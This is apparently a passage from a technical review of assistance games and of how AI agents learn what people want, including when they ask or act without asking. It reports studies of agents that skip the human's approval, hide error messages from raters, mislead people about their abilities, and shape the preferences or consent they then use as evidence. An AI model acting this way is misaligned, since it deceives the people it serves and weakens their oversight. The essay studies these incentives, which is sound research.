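Here p′(U) measures how sharply her chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and a correction is any case where she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains from her judgment. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random. The second term is larger for a toddler in a self-driving car. The car has the correct goal of driving safely to preschool, and the toddler pressing a big red button is very weak evidence of whether it is doing so.

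A designer could make the agent wait more often by making it less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also assume that her decision is the agent's only source of information. If the agent could learn U another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. Their model also has no penalty for waiting. In the counter example, a penalty greater than 2 would make the agent act at once.

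### When a rational human isn't enough

The person in the off-switch game knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets each player see only part of what determines the value.

In their main example, she wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has a piece of code that works on one version, and only the agent knows whether it is legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

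| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always waits for her approval. On version 1.0, she doesn't know whether running the code would earn 3 or lose 5, so she should refuse. On version 2.0, she should approve. The average reward is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The human and the agent do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits for her decision only when the code is modern. With legacy code, they earn 3 or lose 1. With modern code, they earn 5, or 0 when she blocks it because it would crash her system. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75. This is the best possible pair of policies, so the agent should sometimes act without asking her, even if she is perfectly rational.

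By waiting, the agent can now inform the human as well as query her. If she knows the agent's policy, she can tell from the wait that the code is modern. But the result doesn't depend on her noticing this. If she ignored it, she would still refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, and the agent's best reply would be the same.

If the agent could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2, and it could safely wait every time. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal whenever she knows everything relevant that the agent knows, or the agent can tell her all of it. Never waiting is optimal when the agent knows everything relevant that she knows. These results hold even if neither knows the full state of the world.

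The agent can wait less often when the human's information improves. In a variant with three system versions, if she sees only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2, the best agent always waits, and the pair earn 1 on average. If she sees the full number, the best agent runs one of its two types of code without asking her, and the average rises to 4/3. The full number lets the pair run the code in every case except the one that would lose 5, but only if she knows which type she is being asked about. She can tell because the agent waits for only one type.

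Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the agent send one more message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. More information and more communication never lower the reward of the best pair, so in these games the reward rises while oversight falls. That is an improvement only if the reward includes everything she cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that it may not, and she may value being asked for reasons the payoffs leave out. Their results cover only a single round with free approvals, and they don't know how often cases like these arise in practice.

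Both off-switch games assume that human and agent have exactly the same reward. *The Oversight Game* (2025) considers repeated choices between asking and acting when the two rewards are only nearly the same. Suppose each player's reward is within κ of a common one at every step. If acting is at least as good for the agent as asking, then acting instead of asking leaves the human worse off by at most 4κ / (1 − γ). With κ = 0.01, this bound is 0.4 for γ = 0.9 and 4 for γ = 0.99, so small differences in reward can add up to a large loss over a long task.

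### Ratings from people who see only part of the work

Many AI assistants learn from people's ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a simple version, raters compare two pieces of the assistant's work, an algorithm estimates a reward function from their choices, and the assistant is then trained to maximise it. Emmons and colleagues describe this as a POAG in which the human's only action is to choose the piece of work she prefers.

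*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the rater doesn't see everything the assistant did. The paper assumes that she forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, based on how good she believes each piece of work is. Standard RLHF treats her choices as though she had seen everything, so it produces an assistant that maximises how good its work looks to her, which is not always how good it is.

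In one example, an assistant installs software for a user and can hide the error messages from her. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a success message always appears when it does. A working installation is worth 1 to her, a failure she can see is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −2 because she will build on it. If the log is blank, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing, which is worth 0, and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so the expected value is −0.4.

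| What the assistant does | True average | Average as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0 | 0 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.4 |

Training on her ratings would teach the assistant to hide its errors. If she knew that it always hid them, she would recognise every blank log as a failure and rate it as one. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the assistant's exact policy would give feedback that is accurate on average, but they call this case unrealistic.

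They distinguish two ways such training can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the assistant makes the rater overestimate its work more than she would if it behaved as well as possible. In overjustification, it gives up real value so that she underestimates its work less, for instance by filling the output with needlessly detailed logs. They prove that if what she sees is fully determined by what happened, an assistant that maximises how its work looks but falls short of the best true result must be doing at least one of these.

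An assistance game rewards the agent for the actual outcome. In the logging example earlier in this section, the agent's reward depended on whether the experiment really worked, so it earned more by revealing its failures. Lang and colleagues' assistant earns more by concealing its failures because its reward is the human's impression of the outcome.

If designers know how the rater forms beliefs about what she can't see, they can correct for this when interpreting her choices. Lang and colleagues found in small experiments that this can improve the result, but it can't always recover what she wants. Her score of −0.4 for a blank log could mean that she values doing nothing at 0 and a hidden failure at −2, or doing nothing at −0.5 and a hidden failure at 0, since 0.2 × (−2) and 0.8 × (−0.5) both equal −0.4. If she only ever sees these two outcomes as the same blank log, more ratings won't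 show which pair of values is right. This kind of ambiguity disappears in some settings, but in others it is large enough to allow arbitrarily bad results. If the assistant turned on logging, she could rate the two outcomes separately, which would show how much each one matters to her.

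## Do trained assistants learn to ask by acting?

The robots that probed drivers and cooks did so because their designers had built a measure of information into the planner. A trained assistant instead practises with a partner and is rewarded only when the job goes well, so it should learn to query by acting if doing so helps the job more than it hinders it.

### Two partners with no way to talk

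Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained pairs of neural networks on a small grid. One network, the principal, stands in for the human, and the other is the assistant. Only the principal's input identifies which of two kinds of object to collect. Each object of the right kind adds 1 to the pair's reward, and each of the wrong kind subtracts 1. The two move at the same time for ten steps and can't exchange messages, so the assistant has to infer the target from the principal's movements.

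The target changes from one episode to the next, and neither network receives any reward information until the episode is over, so the assistant can't find the target by trial and error. Over many episodes, it can only learn how to infer the target from what the principal does. This requires remembering what the principal has done so far, and an assistant without memory collected nothing.

In the simplest version, both networks saw the whole 5 × 5 grid. The pair averaged 4.6, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained alone and 4.9 for a pair in which both knew the target. Woodward and colleagues then penalized the pair 0.4 for every step the principal took. With this penalty, a lone principal averaged 1.2 and the pair averaged 3.6. The assistant collected 3.2 of the pair's total, having learned to draw conclusions even when the principal stood still.

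In another version, each network saw only the cells next to its own, and the objects lay around the edge of the grid. The assistant stayed beside the principal until it saw a move that revealed the target, then left to collect objects by itself. It spent time getting a better view, but it was waiting for a move that the principal would have made anyway, so this wasn't a query by action.

The assistant learned to make a real query on a tiny L-shaped grid with one object. Each step by the principal carried a penalty of 0.1, and in half of the tasks the assistant already knew whether the pair wanted the object. The principal couldn't tell which tasks those were, so always volunteering the answer would have wasted its steps half the time. When the assistant didn't know, it moved to where the principal could see it. The principal then moved until it saw the object, and took one more step towards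 it only if the object was worth collecting.

If the object is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, an assistant that doesn't know which gains nothing on average by taking it. An assistant that learns the value from the principal takes only good objects and earns 0.5 on average. The principal loses 0.1 for each step, so the answer is worth having if the principal needs fewer than five steps to give it. In the trained pairs, the assistant earned 0.5 on average and the principal lost 0.1, the penalty for one step.

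Nobody had programmed this exchange or rewarded either network for exchanging information. But there were only eight possible tasks, and Woodward and colleagues trained and tested the pairs on the same eight. The signal also had meaning only for two networks that had learned it together.

### Ten people and ten assistants

In the last experiment, people took the principal's place. They collected either lemons or plums on a 5 × 5 grid, with an assistant that saw only an image of its surroundings. Ten people who were unfamiliar with the research each played 20 games with one of ten trained assistants and 20 games alone.

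| Players | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained principal and assistant | 4.6 |
| Person and assistant | 4.2 |
| Trained principal alone | 3.9 |
| Person alone | 3.8 |

The assistants helped, but in 12% of games they collected only the wrong fruit. In the other games, people and assistants averaged 4.7, about the same as the trained pairs. These averages imply a score of about 0.5 in the wrong-fruit games, though rounding makes that figure uncertain. If so, the assistant would no longer help if it misread people in more than about 21% of games.

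Woodward and colleagues attribute the misreadings to co-adaptation, meaning that the assistant had learned the habits of one particular partner. They saw a clear case in the version with the narrow view, where each trained pair tended to start every episode by moving in the same direction, but the direction differed between training runs. A principal from one run would confuse an assistant from another, and a person has not been part of any run. This is the problem of mismatched conventions again. They suggest training each assistant with a population of partners.

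In the fruit game, the assistant never knew the target in advance and the person's steps carried no penalty, so her ordinary moves could reveal the target without the assistant asking. The game therefore didn't test whether she would recognise a silent question, such as the assistant stepping into view to request information.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues applied the same basic idea to a much larger game. In their version of Minecraft, the two players share an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where they can move, place one of several types of block, or break a block. The human sees the planned house as a transparent overlay, while the assistant sees only what the two have built and done so far. A block that brings the building closer to the plan adds 1 to the score, and one that takes it further away subtracts 1.

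Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used training method that adjusts an agent's behaviour based on reward and doesn't involve planning ahead. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Crediting it only for its own blocks, along with some other changes, helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant credited this way might stop the human from working so that it could do the work itself.

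Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. From everything that has happened so far, the assistant's network makes four predictions:

- which actions look promising;
- how much reward is still to come;
- which type of block belongs at each position in the finished house;
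- what the human will do next.

Predicting the house takes 11,000 probabilities, one for each of ten possible contents at each of 1,100 positions. This is manageable, while listing every possible house would not be. These probabilities are also enough to estimate the immediate reward, because the game scores each block separately. If the network gives a 60% chance that stone belongs in an empty position, placing stone there is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average.

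The search then simulates many possible continuations. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the history so far, h, the assistant picks the action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried a, and π is the network's initial preference for a. N(h) counts the simulated choices made so far at this point, and N(h, a) counts those that picked a. The second term favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly.
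2. The search draws a human action at random from the network's prediction.
3. It adds both actions to the history, estimates their reward and predicts the goal again in the light of what the simulated human did.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it hasn't seen before. There it uses the network's prediction of future reward, and it passes the total back to update Q for every action along the way.

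The assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often. During training, it plays many games with a simulated human. The network learns from the search's choices, the rewards, the human's actions and the true plan, which the training program has access to.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the assistants over 1,000 games with houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training and a simulated human that imitated real players:

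| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the human placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| PPO | 0% | 203 |
| PPO with the changes above | 7% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27% | 158 |

The house was also more complete at the end, at 80% with AssistanceZero compared with 71% when the simulated human built alone.

### Choosing a practice partner

The Minecraft assistant could have become as dependent on its training partner as Woodward and colleagues' assistants were. To reduce this risk, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games, half alone and half with an experienced player as assistant. They then compared several kinds of simulated human with these recordings.

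Simulated humans trained only to earn reward built much faster than real people. After five minutes they had finished 96% or more of the house, while real people had finished 42%. Those that only copied the recordings had finished 18% or less. The best match combined copying with search and reached 44%. When Laidlaw and colleagues paired the assistants with other simulated humans, those that had practised with the reward-trained builders were the least helpful. Other methods that assume people choose nearly perfectly may have the same problem.

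Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants in ways that resemble common practice for language models. One learned to predict the human's next action, like a tool that completes a programmer's code. The other then learned to copy the experienced assistant. With the best simulated human, these two assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, while the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% and cut the human's blocks from 245 to 179. The copying assistant had only nine recorded games to learn from, so its poor result is weak evidence of what imitation could achieve with more data. They didn't include training on human ratings because a single step to the left or right is hard to judge in isolation.

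Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the copying assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with a human expert, in an order that varied between people. On average, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than when building alone. Some praised it for removing several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

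### Were the wrong blocks questions?

AssistanceZero can, in principle, place a block to see how the person reacts. Its search predicts the goal again after each simulated human action, so it can account for what a reaction would reveal, which QMDP can't do.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that a row of ten more blocks belongs on top of a wall. Placing one trial block has an expected immediate reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so an assistant that considered only immediate reward wouldn't place it. But if the person always removes a wrong block and leaves a correct one, the assistant learns from the trial whether to lay the other nine. If the row belongs there, the pair earns 10 points, and if it doesn't, removing the block earns back the lost point. So the trial's expected reward is 0.4 × 10 = 4, ignoring the time it takes.

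An assistant without this motive can receive the same correction. If it thinks the row is 60% likely, each block is worth 0.2 immediately, and it builds because it expects to be right. If it is wrong, the person corrects it and it learns just as much. In both cases, an observer would see a block placed and then removed.

The overbuilt walls described earlier look more like a mistaken guess than a query, because a single block would have been enough to test the height. We can't tell from the results either, because the share of the house built and the number of human actions improve whether the assistant seeks corrections or merely uses them. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the trained network helps just as much when it acts without searching, so it may have no explicit plan to inspect for a motive.

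The evidence that trained assistants learn to ask by acting is strongest on the L-shaped grid, the smallest environment, where the assistant's step into view had no use except as a query. In Minecraft, nearly every informative action is also ordinary building work, and mistakes are easy to undo, so the assistant can learn a great deal about what the person wants without choosing actions for that purpose.

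### How often language models ask

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training on human ratings discourages language models from asking questions, because it rewards a single reply. They propose letting a model practise whole conversations with a simulated user whose task it doesn't know, while another model judges whether the task got done. They haven't tried this yet. Other researchers have measured how often existing assistants ask when a request leaves something out.

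Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They took complete questions and removed details such as the place, the period or the technical terms, and gave the agents no hint that anything was missing. With all of these details removed from one set of questions, the agents responded as follows:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
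|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 13% | 87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1% | 6% | 93% |

Across three sets of questions, the answers' scores fell by 26% to 65% when judged against the original question. The citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, but the reports often answered a different question. For example, one question was about using a drug to stop bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the operation wasn't mentioned, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs.

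Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing.

Agents ask much more often when they have an explicit way to do so. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long office, programming and tool-use tasks. They gave five models, all since superseded, a tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 81% to 97% of trials, depending on the type of task. Gemini 3 Flash used it in half of the tool-use trials but never in the programming ones.

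Agents don't always need to ask about missing information. Pu and colleagues ran agents on the incomplete tasks first to find out which missing details mattered. In 35 of the 100 programming tasks, the agents reliably worked out the missing information themselves. Vague wording was sometimes more harmful than leaving a detail out, because a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong guess.

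How often an assistant asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares combinations of models and harnesses. The rate of clarification requests varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, with standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 percentage points. A low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't tell when something is missing.

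Some researchers train models specifically to ask. In *CLEAT* (2026), the trained agent asked questions about 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included complete instructions, the agent correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time. The second figure matters because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first.

Figures from everyday use are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions through the company's programming interface and its coding agent, Claude Code. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. These rates don't show how many of the questions were necessary, or how often the agent should have asked and didn't.

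### What the questions gain and what they cost

Asking questions can recover much of the performance an assistant loses when a request is vague. On Pu and colleagues' tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every task at least once in three attempts when it had the full instructions. With information missing, it completed 47% of tasks when it could not ask and 78% when it could. In programming, being able to ask raised GPT-5.2's rate from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and did not improve by this measure.

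Asking more questions doesn't guarantee a larger gain. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both improved by 32 percentage points on the tool-use tasks, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. An AI judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 trials that included questions.

Pu and colleagues also changed what Claude Sonnet 4.5 believed about the user's time. They ran 300 tool-use trials with each description and measured the gain in the share of intermediate goals it reached:

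| What the model read about the user | Questions asked | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |

The first 124 questions gained about 0.13 points each, the next 62 about 0.11, and the next 80 only about 0.03. If a question is as much trouble to the user as losing 0.05 points, the model should ask about as often as it does with no description.

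But the experiment doesn't show how much trouble a question causes. The simulated user was never interrupted or impatient, and Pu and colleagues didn't account for the value of anyone's time. The simulated user also had the missing information at hand and was willing to supply it. Tang and colleagues' human reviewers often failed to mention the fact that would have corrected a plan, while simulated users mentioned it much more reliably. The gains from asking real people may therefore be smaller.

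Extra questions can harm the work as well as annoy the user. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which trains models to ask questions before they start a programming task, reports that irrelevant or unusable answers can cancel out the benefit of further questions. *CONTRA* (2026) tries to avoid such questions by writing programs for different possible answers and running them. If the programs behave differently, the question is worth considering. This test is close to measuring the value of information, but the user may not care about the difference in behaviour. With all four coding agents tested, *CONTRA* had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones.

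### Drafts that prompt a correction

Researchers have done very little to test whether language-model assistants deliberately use task actions as queries. The experiments above count spoken questions, and several have the assistant ask them before it starts work. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), for example, a coding agent can propose an interpretation for a simulated client to confirm or correct, but only in a separate phase before it starts building. This two-phase arrangement, also used in active reward learning, prevents the agent from using an early version of the program to find out what the client wants.

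People reveal missing information when they see finished work. To find realistic omissions, Wen and colleagues asked three junior researchers to use a research agent for two weeks and to reword their questions whenever an answer disappointed them. Wen and colleagues collected 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of them, the final question added information, most often the scope of the question or the correct technical term.

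The disappointing report therefore worked as a query, although the agent hadn't intended it as one. To answer it, the researcher had to read a long report, work out what was wrong with it and, because the agent couldn't continue the conversation, start again with a new question. A short outline might have drawn out the same correction with much less effort, but the study didn't try one.

Something similar happens with coding agents. *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a summary of the Anthropic study by the company Darwin AI, reports that 32% of people's interruptions supplied missing technical context. The work in progress may have shown them what the agent lacked. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%. Offering a choice comes closer to showing a draft, but the figures don't show whether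 the agent had built any of the options first.

*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes something much closer to a query by action. An assistant would identify what it is unsure about, then choose the kind of rough draft most likely to resolve that uncertainty. For a literature review, it might show a provisional list of papers with comments on the parts it is least sure of, and the user could delete or star papers. Each deletion would improve the review and give the assistant evidence of what the user wants. This is a design proposal, so there are no figures yet for how much it would save.

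The right kind of draft depends on how long the user expects to keep the result. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) examines screens and controls that an AI system generates on request. Participants in its study suggested that the system could show a rough version or several alternatives. A rough version also signals that the design is still open to change. But participants saw little reason for the system to keep asking about changes to something they would use only briefly.

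Drafts can also change what people want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) finds that users often form their preferences during the exchange, and that suggestions influence those preferences. Users also sometimes answer questions they have no strong feelings about. When an assistant shows a user two layouts and she picks one, it may be learning an existing preference, helping to create a new one, or recording a choice she barely cares about. The paper recommends presenting suggestions as provisional and letting users mark an answer as tentative, so the system can give it less weight.

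## When does querying by action go wrong?

When a person reacts to a draft or a probe, the agent can learn only which objective on its list fits best. If the right one isn't on the list, the agent settles on a wrong one and can become very confident in it.

### When the true objective is missing

Suppose the agent has put out ten ingredients and thinks a person is equally likely to want soup or a sandwich. She actually wants pesto, so she takes basil four times in a row. In the agent's model, someone making soup takes basil 6% of the time, and someone making a sandwich takes it 2% of the time. Each time she takes basil, the odds of soup triple. After four times, the odds are 81 to 1, and the agent is about 99% sure she wants soup.

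Someone making soup would take basil four times in a row only about once in 77,000 attempts, so soup explains the choices very poorly. But Bayes' rule only compares the objectives on the list, and after the results are rescaled to add up to 1, they no longer show how poorly all the objectives fit.

One remedy is to let the agent doubt its whole list. Suppose it starts with a 10% suspicion that β is 0, so that her choices have nothing to do with either dish and she takes each of the ten ingredients equally often. After four handfuls of basil, the weights are:

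- soup: 0.45 × 0.06⁴ ≈ 5.8 in a million
- sandwich: 0.45 × 0.02⁴ ≈ 0.07 in a million
- β = 0: 0.1 × 0.1⁴ = 10 in a million

The agent is now 63% sure that her choices reveal nothing about the two dishes. If it splits that 63% evenly between them, its overall belief in soup is 68% instead of 99%. After eight handfuls this belief falls to 54%, so further evidence makes the agent unsure again.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) builds this kind of doubt into a robot arm that learns from people's pushes. In one example, the arm is carrying a cup, and a person pushes the arm away from her body. The robot's objectives include the distance to the table but not the distance to people. Her push also happens to lower the arm, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

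Tracking every combination of β and objective would be too slow while the arm is moving, so the robot estimates β from wasted effort:

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is her push, u\* is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot models, and k is the number of dimensions of the push (7 for an arm with seven joints). Suppose a push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered the arm just as far. If she used 1.1 units, β is about 17, so she probably meant to lower it. If she used 5 units, mostly sideways, β is about 0.15, so she was probably correcting something else, and the robot learns less from the push.

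Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. When people corrected something the robot had no concept of, the cautious robot stayed significantly closer to the motion they wanted than a robot that learned from every push. People also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot. When they corrected something the robot did know about, the two robots did about equally well.

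The remedy limits the damage but doesn't supply the missing objective, as *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) stresses. It may also interfere with teaching, because people who exaggerate a movement to make their goal clearer waste effort too, and this test could dismiss their signals as irrelevant.

A probe can make the problem worse by forcing an answer. If the agent lays out only the ingredients for soup and a sandwich, someone who wants pesto has to take one set or the other. Leaving the other ingredients within reach lets her show that both guesses are wrong.

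### When people are still finding out what they like

Even if the list is complete, the person may not know which objective is hers. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. The bandit offers several options, each with an unknown average payoff. In each round, the person suggests an option, and the robot chooses that option or a different one. The person sees the payoff, but the robot sees only her suggestions.

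Suppose a person knows how much she likes eggs but has barely tried porridge. A robot that serves whatever she has asked for most often would do well if she knew her own tastes and only occasionally asked for the wrong dish. But if she always asks for whatever has seemed best so far, one bad bowl of porridge may put her off it. Once she and the robot both choose eggs in the same round, they choose eggs forever, even if she would have liked porridge better on average. The robot treats each repeated order as more evidence that she prefers eggs, though she has learned nothing new.

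Chan and colleagues simulated games of 50 rounds with four options that each paid 1 or 0. They trained one robot for each type of learner and another for a person who already knows the best option but sometimes chooses at random. The table shows how each robot changed the total payoff compared with no help:

| How the simulated human learns | Robot models her learning | Robot assumes she already knows |
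|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option that paid, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising options she has rarely tried | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that ignored the human's learning was worse than no help for four of the five types of learner. The near-optimal learner lost a little even when the robot had the right model, which Chan and colleagues attribute to the robot's imperfect training.

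The human who repeats an option after a reward and switches otherwise is a mediocre learner on her own, but she gained the most from help. The robot can tell exactly from her next suggestion whether the last option gave a reward, so it can do the learning for her. With help, she fell 3.5 short of always choosing the best option, almost matching the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

In another version, the robot either chose an option itself or let the person choose. It learned to try the options evenly first, so that she could form an opinion, then to watch her choose, and finally to pick her favourite. This suggests that before an agent uses an action as a query, it may have to give the person enough experience to answer.

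All of these people were simulated, and nobody knows which learning rule real users follow. A robot that assumes the wrong rule can do harm. But the robot trained on the first type in the table helped all four imperfect learners, so a rough model may sometimes be enough.

### When people act on false or forgotten beliefs

Someone who knows what she wants may still look for it in the wrong place. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of a person who misremembers where she left her phone and searches several places that seem irrelevant, although her choices are sensible given what she believes.

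Suppose the agent knows that the phone is on the sofa, and it sees her open the drawer where she keeps tea towels. Before she opened it, the agent thought she was equally likely to want a towel or the phone. If she wants a towel, she opens this drawer 90% of the time. If she wants the phone and remembers where it is, she opens the drawer only 5% of the time, so an agent that assumes she has a perfect memory becomes 95% sure she wants a towel. But suppose there is a 40% chance that she has forgotten where the phone is, in which case she tries this drawer half the time. Then she opens it 23% of the time when she wants the phone (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5), and the agent should be only 80% sure she wants a towel.

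Zhu and colleagues model the person's memory. Their simulated person stores what she has seen, but some of those memories decay or change, and she acts on what she now remembers. The assistant keeps many guesses about how good her memory is and what it currently contains, and gives more weight to those that predict her next action. In a simulated maze, the assistant estimated her memory accurately in fewer than 100 steps. This could help it decide whether to remind her of something or tell her what to do.

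However, the assistant already knows the maze, the person's reward and the general way her memory fails. Inferring an unknown goal along with her beliefs is harder, because a strange goal and a false belief can produce the same action. An action that corrects the belief can sometimes show which one explains her behavior. If the agent puts the phone on the table in front of her and she keeps rummaging, she probably wants a towel rather than the phone.

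### When a probe costs more than expected

In the earlier kitchen example, laying out both sets of ingredients was worth 8.5 and asking was worth 8. Suppose laying them out also has a 2% chance of spoiling a piece of fish that she values at 30 and can't replace. That lowers the value of laying them out by 0.6, to 7.9, so the agent should ask. The Bellman equation accounts for this loss only if the agent's model includes it. If the model leaves out spoilage, the agent will still value laying out the ingredients at 8.5 and will do that instead of asking.

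The agent may also be unsure how much a probe bothers the person. If one person in ten hates finding her kitchen rearranged as much as losing 10 points, the average penalty rises by one point. Her annoyance can distort the answer too. She may put all the ingredients away because the agent has been interfering, even if she wants one of the dishes.

One reply is to include these penalties in the reward and probe only in ways that are easy to undo. Fern and colleagues did something like this by not letting their kitchen helper pour. This works for harms the designers can foresee, but a separate limit on irreversible actions is safer when they can't.

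### Revealing a preference or shaping it

An assistance game treats θ as fixed, but in real life a probe may alter the preference that it measures.

Suppose a person values soup at 10 and a sandwich at 4. The agent succeeds at making soup 60% of the time and sandwiches 90% of the time, so it should make soup, which scores 6 on average. But by repeatedly putting out bread, it could make her value a sandwich at 10 and soup at 4. Making sandwiches would then score 9 on average by her new tastes and 3.6 by her old ones. Changing her tastes would therefore raise the agent's average score by 3 if it is scored on the new tastes, but lower it by 2.4 if it is scored on the old ones.

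Scoring the agent on her original tastes removes this incentive, but it also makes the agent ignore changes she welcomes. If she takes up running and starts wanting bigger breakfasts, an agent that still optimizes for last year's θ will serve her badly. The model gives no basis for deciding whether her old or new tastes should count.

A person can learn what she likes without her preferences changing. In the bandit experiments, the average payoffs never changed, so trying an option only showed the human what it was worth to her. But from the outside, someone who discovers that she likes porridge looks much like someone who has come to like it because she is offered it so often. Designers could test for this by varying which option different users see first and how often they see each one. If later choices follow the order or frequency, the queries are probably shaping users' preferences in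 part. Offering the options evenly, as the exploring robot did, reduces this risk but can't rule it out.

### Misleading probes and consent

People can draw false conclusions from an agent's actions without noticing. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a robot that can carry two plates to the table but brings only one. The person assumes it can't manage more and fetches the rest herself. In one version of the paper's calculation, the robot earns 2.8 and the person earns 2 if she trusts it, compared with 2.4 and 4 if she allows for the possibility of a trick.

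In another experiment, ten people balanced a simulated pendulum with a robot that was rewarded for keeping the pendulum upright and received extra reward when the person did more of the work. One version of the robot helped throughout, while the other deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start. With the second version, people did significantly more of the steering, but the pendulum was upright for less of the time. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted the pendulum upright was 5.60 for the first version and 3.45 for the second. Yet they felt they understood both versions about equally well.

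In this study, the person was unsure of the robot's objective, rather than the robot being unsure of hers, and the two had different rewards. A shared reward would remove the robot's motive to exploit her, but the false listing on the computing cluster showed that an agent may also mislead someone for her own benefit. She might not agree to that, even if it gave her a higher payoff.

Explicit approval may not reliably show what a person wants either. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes an assistant that must get consent before any major action. As the assistant becomes part of a user's life, it builds rapport with her because trusting users are easier to assist. She then approves things she would have refused without that rapport. The case is hypothetical, but it illustrates how an agent could influence the approval it uses as evidence of θ.

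A person could give an assistant general permission to try things out, so that it needn't interrupt her before every probe. A stricter rule would allow only probes that still work after the assistant has explained them. Under this rule, the assistant could lay out two sets of ingredients and tell her that it wants to see which one she takes, but it couldn't use a false listing, because she would no longer believe the listing after the assistant explained it.

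### Is there a single utility function to discover?

So far, we have assumed that the person has a true θ, even if it is missing from the list, unknown to her or changing. Spizzirri argues that a true θ may not exist, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function, however, puts every outcome on one scale, so it must rank any two outcomes as equal or one above the other.

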